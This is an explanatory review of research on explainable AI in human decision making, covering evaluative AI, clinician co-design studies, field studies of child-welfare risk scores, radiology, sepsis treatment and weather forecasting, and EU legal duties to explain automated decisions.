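In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller criticizes the usual approach, in which a system recommends an answer and then gives reasons for it. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the person considers possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could see what supports it and what doesn't, then compare it with heart failure. Existing techniques, such as feature attributions and similar cases, could supply much of the evidence.

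*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version based on *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely a fact is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose low kidney function appears in 60% of prescriptions that should be rejected and 20% of those that should be confirmed. The ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3, so the fact supports rejection. If a normal blood count appears in 40% of the first group and 80% of the second, its ratio is 0.5, which counts against rejection. If the two facts are independent within each group, the combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio, so separate pieces of evidence are added instead of multiplied.

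In this invented case, the evidence favours "reject" overall, but "reject" can still be the less likely answer. If only one prescription in five normally needs rejecting, the odds of rejection start at 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%. A pharmacist who sees only the evidence could easily mistake it for a verdict, so a tool that works this way would also need to show her how common rejections are.

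In experiments by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw recommendations or only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations, plausibly because people who have to reach their own conclusion will sometimes miss one they could have copied. The small experiment with high-school graduates gives weak support for the related idea of showing an answer with arguments on both sides.

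*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) already applies this approach in a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, based on visual features of the image. The approach takes more effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the extra effort can be worthwhile when the stakes are higher and the decision maker is accountable and has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. A pharmacist with 200 prescriptions to screen can't investigate competing hypotheses for each one, but a team choosing a cancer treatment might want to.

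### What clinicians asked for

Naiseh and colleagues asked clinicians to design the explanations themselves. After watching sixteen clinicians skip or misapply explanations, the team recruited eight more for two online *co-design* sessions, in which future users sketch and discuss designs with researchers. Over about two hours, the clinicians in each session heard about the errors in the earlier study, discussed how AI could help with prescriptions, then sketched their own designs and presented them to the group.

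The researchers sorted the ideas into four themes:

| Theme | Examples from the sessions |
|---|---|
| Layers of detail | A short summary of the local and counterfactual explanations, with the full versions underneath |
| User control | Choosing the order of the factors, grouping related ones, hiding minor ones, or asking "what if?" |
| Cues | Red, yellow and green for confidence; dates on example cases; a warning that patient data are missing |
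| Adaptation | More detail for complex cases; smoking at the top of the list if the patient smokes |

The clinician can tailor an explanation (user control), or the software can do it (adaptation). Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, treat interactivity and adaptability as the two fundamental aspects of these interfaces. They argue that adaptation matters because users differ and one person's needs can change over time.

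Many of the requests addressed problems seen in the earlier study. A summary would help people who stopped reading long lists. Dates on similar cases would let a doctor discount an old prescription, and a warning about missing data would show her that the explanation might be incomplete. One clinician wanted to exclude cases from before 2010, because healthcare and lifestyles had changed since then.

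From both studies, the researchers drew five principles:

- *Design for engagement.* Present information in stages, or mention that other experts have used the explanation to judge the recommendation.
- *Challenge habits.* Teach people why explanations matter, or show the explanation before the recommendation so that they are more likely to read it.
- *Guide attention.* Lead the reader to the relevant parts, without steering them towards accepting or rejecting the recommendation.
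- *Add friction.* Slow people down, for instance by warning someone who has spent very little time on an explanation.
- *Support training and learning.* Teach people to interpret explanations before they use the tool, and let them take notes or compare cases.

Naiseh and colleagues proposed these principles without testing whether they improve decisions. The clinicians' sketches show what a few people thought they would use, but the experiments on food and X-rays give good reason not to treat such preferences as a guide to performance. In 2024, Naiseh and four co-authors published a design framework, also called C-XAI, with templates and guidance for designers. They evaluated it in two stages and report that it could help designers build interfaces with trust calibration in mind, but this doesn't show that people make better decisions with those interfaces.

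### Friction and control

The principles conflict with much of what the clinicians wanted, because friction slows people down and the clinicians mostly asked for features that would let them finish sooner. Naiseh and colleagues recognize that friction can cause *reactance*, in which people who feel deprived of their freedom to choose reject the tool altogether. A pharmacist who resents daily warnings may stop following the tool's good advice as well as its bad advice.

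The poorer ratings in the meal and veterinary experiments suggest that friction makes tools less popular, but neither experiment measured whether people would stop using them.

Giving users more control avoids this problem, but the researchers warn that letting people tailor explanations could bias how they calibrate their trust. Two clinicians wanted global explanations to leave out anything below 15%. Suppose the pharmacist applied that rule to a single recommendation, where kidney function accounts for 20% and ten smaller factors account for 8% each. She would see only kidney function and miss the factors behind the other 80%.

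Grouping facts into one value can hide just as much. If years of smoking add 12 points to a patient's estimated risk and having quit long ago takes off 10, the combined value for smoking would be 2 points. The pharmacist would conclude that smoking hardly mattered, although the tool had given heavy weight to two facts that nearly cancel out.

One clinician wanted to exclude the patient's age from future explanations. If the tool still uses age in its recommendations, leaving it out makes the explanation less faithful. Letting users decide what counts as a similar patient is also risky, because someone who already has an answer in mind could adjust the setting until the examples support it.

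These problems come mainly from letting people remove information. A designer could let the pharmacist rearrange factors and open or close the details, but have the interface always show the strongest factor against the recommendation and the combined weight of anything hidden. This would keep some of the benefit of control while making it harder for her to see only what she expects. This design, like the principles, would need testing.

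Friction might also be more acceptable if it were rare. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. With the well-calibrated tool from earlier, a 30-second pause on all 200 prescriptions would take the pharmacist 100 minutes. Pausing only on the 100 with low scores would take 50 minutes and still cover 40 of the 50 errors, though she could still miss them.

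This depends on the confidence scores being accurate. With the overconfident version of the tool, 30 of its 70 errors would pass without a pause. The hospital could guard against this by also asking the pharmacist for a first answer on a random sample of high-scoring prescriptions. That would add a little work, but checking those cases afterwards would show whether the high scores are accurate enough to justify skipping the pause.

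## What happens to explanations in real workplaces and products?

In most experiments on explanations, everything the participant needs is on the screen. At work, people also take phone calls, examine patients, consult colleagues and answer to managers, and they may use the same tool for years. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that most studies of people and AI are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. It argues that researchers need to spend time inside organizations to see how pressure, deadlines and scarce resources affect decisions.

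### A risk score without reasons

One detailed field study comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a hotline takes reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Since 2016, its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years, based on administrative records. The tool displays a score from 1 to 20. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. To close a case with a score of 18 or higher without an investigation, the supervisor must use an override procedure.

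For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They listened in on 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The county had published documentation about it but told its own staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The staff worked out their own explanations. They bet on what a score would be, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and ran informal counterfactual tests by comparing the tool's scores with and without a particular relative.

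The workers' theories about the score were partly right. Most thought repeated reports about a family raised the score, which they do. Many also thought the score rose with the number of people in a report. That is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lower it. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and experiences like this made some workers distrust the tool.

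Secrecy didn't entirely prevent the behaviour that the administrators feared, either. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, said they didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them if this would raise the score unfairly.

Even without explanations, workers could recognize some bad scores because they knew things the tool didn't. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents kept reporting each other during a dispute, and each report pushed the score up. An earlier analysis of the county's records by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers reliably overrode erroneous scores, and these observations suggest how they did it.

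*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), by some of the same researchers, credits the workers with reducing racial disparities in the tool's results. One worker told the researchers that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Knowledge from outside the system can therefore expose errors that a faithful explanation of the score might not. An explanation could still save time by showing the screener that the father's record was responsible for the score, so she knew which fact to question.

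### Agreeing without trusting

Some workers also said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own best judgement. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores. Nobody knew what rate was acceptable, but several workers felt they had sometimes exceeded it.

Workers also had to write a justification to override a high score. The tool's designers had intended this to slow them down and make them reflect, but workers found it tedious and saw little value in it. When they used the form to report a possible error, they often heard nothing back or received an explanation of why the score was right. Workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, and they discussed its behaviour with one another less.

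These workers had already judged the score to be wrong, so an explanation could do little to improve their judgement. In an experiment, going along with the score would count as overreliance, and the obvious remedy would be a better explanation. Here, an explanation might instead have helped them defend an override. Several also wanted help justifying their decisions to the caseworkers who had to investigate, because they never saw the score.

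In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) showed 12 of the workers ten ideas for a new interface, though not everyone saw every idea. One idea was a list of the factors that the tool had and hadn't considered, and six of the eight who saw it liked it. All eight who saw a design for adding and removing factors expected it to help.

The workers wanted the details behind each factor, not just its name. "This is the mother's fourth referral" meant little to one screener without the contents of the earlier reports, which might all concern the same incident. The workers were also uneasy about comparisons with similar past cases, which clinicians had rated highly in the prescription study. Two families with similar administrative records can still differ in what matters most, such as who currently lives in the house.

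All five workers who discussed the tool's purpose agreed that it predicted a different kind of risk from the one they were judging. They wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the tool estimated the chance of removal within two years. An explanation could make that difference clear, but the score still wouldn't measure the child's immediate safety.

### Experts who accept part of the advice

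*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) found the same lack of explanation in three departments of a large US hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements without showing why, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department consistently used the AI's results in its final judgements, and its radiologists had put effort into working out how the tool's findings related to their own. The other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results had little influence on their decisions.

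Explaining an AI's recommendations may not be enough to change what experts do. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) met with 24 US intensive-care clinicians over video and asked them to decide treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases came from real patients' past records, so the task was closer to clinical work than most experiments, but the study did not observe bedside care. An existing AI model recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

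Each clinician decided the first case alone. They then saw a recommendation by itself, one with a feature attribution, and one with a chart comparing alternative treatments. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature attribution than with the recommendation alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whether or not the recommendation came with an explanation. Without seeing the recommendation, they had chosen the same treatment 33% of the time.

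These percentages are imprecise because each condition had only 24 decisions. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could explain part of the change in ratings. The researchers had picked cases where the AI departed from what most clinicians had done, which probably lowered agreement.

The think-aloud recordings show more than the percentages do. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

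| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being swayed by the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One clinician saw an AI recommendation to start vasopressors but preferred to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient didn't respond. In most experiments, this would count as rejecting the advice, although the clinician partly agreed with it. Measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance work best when there is one right answer and people either switch to it or don't. For many treatments, nobody can be certain which option was right, even afterwards.

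Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before going further. They could raise the patient's legs or use an ultrasound scanner to find out whether more fluid was likely to help. If the AI disagreed with them, they would learn more from such a test than from a chart of the model's inputs. How much effort an explanation saves therefore depends on what else a person can check, and an experiment that keeps people at a screen rules out some of their best ways to check.

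The explanations also created work for clinicians, who rated cases as significantly harder with the chart of alternatives than without AI. One clinician expected the AI to rely on a pressure measurement near the heart. The feature attribution showed a kidney-related blood value instead, and the clinician spent effort guessing why. Such guessing could be useful if it leads someone to notice a neglected possibility, but it was mostly a distraction for the seven clinicians who made up their own minds anyway.

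### Too slow to use

Weather forecasters have even less time to study a model's reasoning. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, worked with Korea's meteorological institute on explanations for an AI model that predicts rainfall one to six hours ahead. They developed three:

- the model's past performance in the current type of weather, such as a monsoon front;
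- a heat map of the radar data that had influenced the prediction;
- a confidence score for each area of the map.

By technical standards, the explanations were fairly good. The researchers chose the heat-map method that did best in a test of faithfulness, which removes the most influential data first and measures how quickly the predictions get worse. They also recalibrated the confidence scores, which cut the expected calibration error for predictions six hours ahead from 0.320 to 0.003.

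Four forecasters then rated prototypes with and without explanations. They trusted the versions with explanations more, but found the heat maps hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use them or the confidence scores in practice. Forecasters often have to decide quickly, and both displays took too much effort to interpret. The sample was too small to represent the profession, and the forecasters were rating prototypes rather than using them on shift. Still, their answers suggest that explanations shouldn't be chosen for faithfulness alone.

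The record of past performance seems more practical. A forecaster could learn once that the model does poorly in a certain type of weather, then use that knowledge whenever that weather returns, which would take little effort during a busy shift.

People responded better to a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 11 participants who engaged with the explanations found them useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the AI's advice, which helps only if the advice is right. Three complained of too much information, and a few never noticed the explanations.

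### Deadlines, familiarity and blame

Short deadlines can also change how much of a task people hand over to AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment with an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step work by itself. A US company had given job applicants several days for the same assignment. The task was to predict which employees would leave, but the data didn't record who had left.

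Without supervision, the agent tended to invent a substitute for the missing information and then "predict" it from the same facts it had used to invent it, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. This error appeared in 11 of the 20 submissions. People who delegated more finished more of the assignment but were more likely to submit invalid work. Experts more often gave up some progress to examine what the agent was doing. The study didn't test explanations or compare different deadlines, but it does show that when time is short, checking the AI's work takes time away from finishing the job.

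Long experience with a tool may also reduce interest in its explanations. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses. They thought explanations mattered most for establishing trust in a new tool and would matter less once people knew it well. This was a prediction, because the decision-support tools they had used did not run on AI.

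The clinicians also looked at examples in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. This didn't trouble them much as long as the alert was accurate, which the researchers had made sure of in these examples. On a ward, a nurse can't know whether an alert is accurate when it appears, and conflicting reasons might be one of the few signs that something is wrong. If explanations serve mainly to win people's initial trust, they may have little influence by the time the tool makes a rare mistake.

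Whoever makes a decision usually also takes the blame if it's wrong. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues' *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. Some advisers initially missed an invalid choice, but everyone ended up with a valid schedule, in some cases because an AI caught the mistake. People trusted an adviser less after an error, but didn't trust the AI more for correcting it. An expert who expects to be judged this way has a reason to check the AI's advice carefully. In Allegheny County, however, the monitoring focused on when workers overrode the AI, which gave them a reason to agree with it. Experiments that pay a few cents for each correct answer don't reproduce either incentive.

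### Who decides what the screen shows?

Designers and engineers choose most explanations long before a pharmacist or forecaster sees them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organizations. They found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging models rather than the people affected by the models' decisions.

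Users of chat products now often see a summary of the model's reasoning, so explanation-like text reaches far more people than it did in 2020. But it is still hard for companies to know whether the text helps. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed practitioners who work with language software, and they reported that judging the quality and effectiveness of explanations was one of their main challenges. An engineer can test an explanation by fixing the fault it points to and seeing whether the model improves, but to learn whether an explanation helps pharmacists, a company has to give them some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

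Published design guidance solves only part of the problem. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019) advise designers to make clear how well a system performs, which fits what the forecasters seemed to find practical. They also advise letting users find out why the system did what it did, but many people will never open an explanation they have to request, as the unused source links in the experiment with Theta showed. Google's *People + AI Guidebook* presents explanations as a way to calibrate trust and advises teams to test whether showing confidence helps their users, a caution the experiments support.

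*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a long-term case study of a clinical AI project, found that trustworthiness depended on more than explaining how the system worked inside. Some of the intensive-care clinicians expected to decide whether to trust a tool by reading about its methods and clinical trials before they used it, and a chart beside each recommendation can't replace that evidence.

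### What European law requires

Companies may also have to provide explanations by law. The EU's AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public services. Three of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Who it is meant to help | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organization using the system | Instructions on what the system can and can't do, and output that the organization can interpret |
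| 14 | The person overseeing the system | The means to understand, disregard or overrule its output, and to stay aware of automation bias |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) summarizes the first and last of these duties in similar terms. In Article 14, *automation bias* means a tendency towards overreliance. The Act requires only that the people in charge be able to remain aware of this tendency. People who know about overreliance can still accept a wrong recommendation, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

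Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 86 gives people only a limited right to an explanation. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), it covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the system must provide the explanation unless other EU law already grants the same right. If the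 pharmacist's tool counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device, her patients would have no claim under this article.

EU data protection law, the GDPR, gives people further rights when a decision is fully automated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses these rights alongside the AI Act and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

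### Does a legally sufficient explanation help the person deciding?

Suppose a bank's tool recommends refusing a loan because the applicant has high debts and started her job recently. The loan officer follows the recommendation, and the bank later gives the applicant those two reasons. She sees at once that the debt figure is wrong, because she repaid most of her debt last month. The officer had seen the figure too but had no reason to doubt it.

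In this case, an explanation exposes an error because the applicant knows the facts and has a strong reason to check them. This is a good reason to explain decisions to the people they affect, even if the same explanation does little for the officer. But the applicant gets the explanation after the decision and still has to persuade the bank to correct it.

Unlike the applicant, the officer needs a way to check the debt figure before deciding, such as its date or a link to the latest statement. The bank could leave out both and still give the applicant an account of the main elements of the decision. A record of the tool's accuracy for people with new jobs might also help the officer decide how far to trust the tool, but it wouldn't tell the applicant why the bank refused her.

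*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that explanation methods are inadequate for the legal duty to explain decisions, and that the law should interpret "explanation" broadly. It favours the idea of *justifiable AI*. A feature attribution might show that an applicant's postcode lowered her score, but not whether the bank was justified in using it.

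*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes attaching a card to an explanation that describes its limitations for professionals and lay people, and suggests that the cards could help organizations meet the Act's requirements. Like the warning labels proposed for charts, a card would help the officer only if he took the time to read it.

A duty to explain could even encourage people to hide how they decided. If the officer knows that the bank will need reasons, it is easiest to adopt the tool's list as his own, even if he never considered it. An honest account could be awkward, as the case of the Allegheny supervisors shows, although they are outside EU law. One of them ordered an investigation against her own judgement because managers were watching the override rate. That pressure was a main element of the decision, but no explanation of the score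 would have mentioned it.
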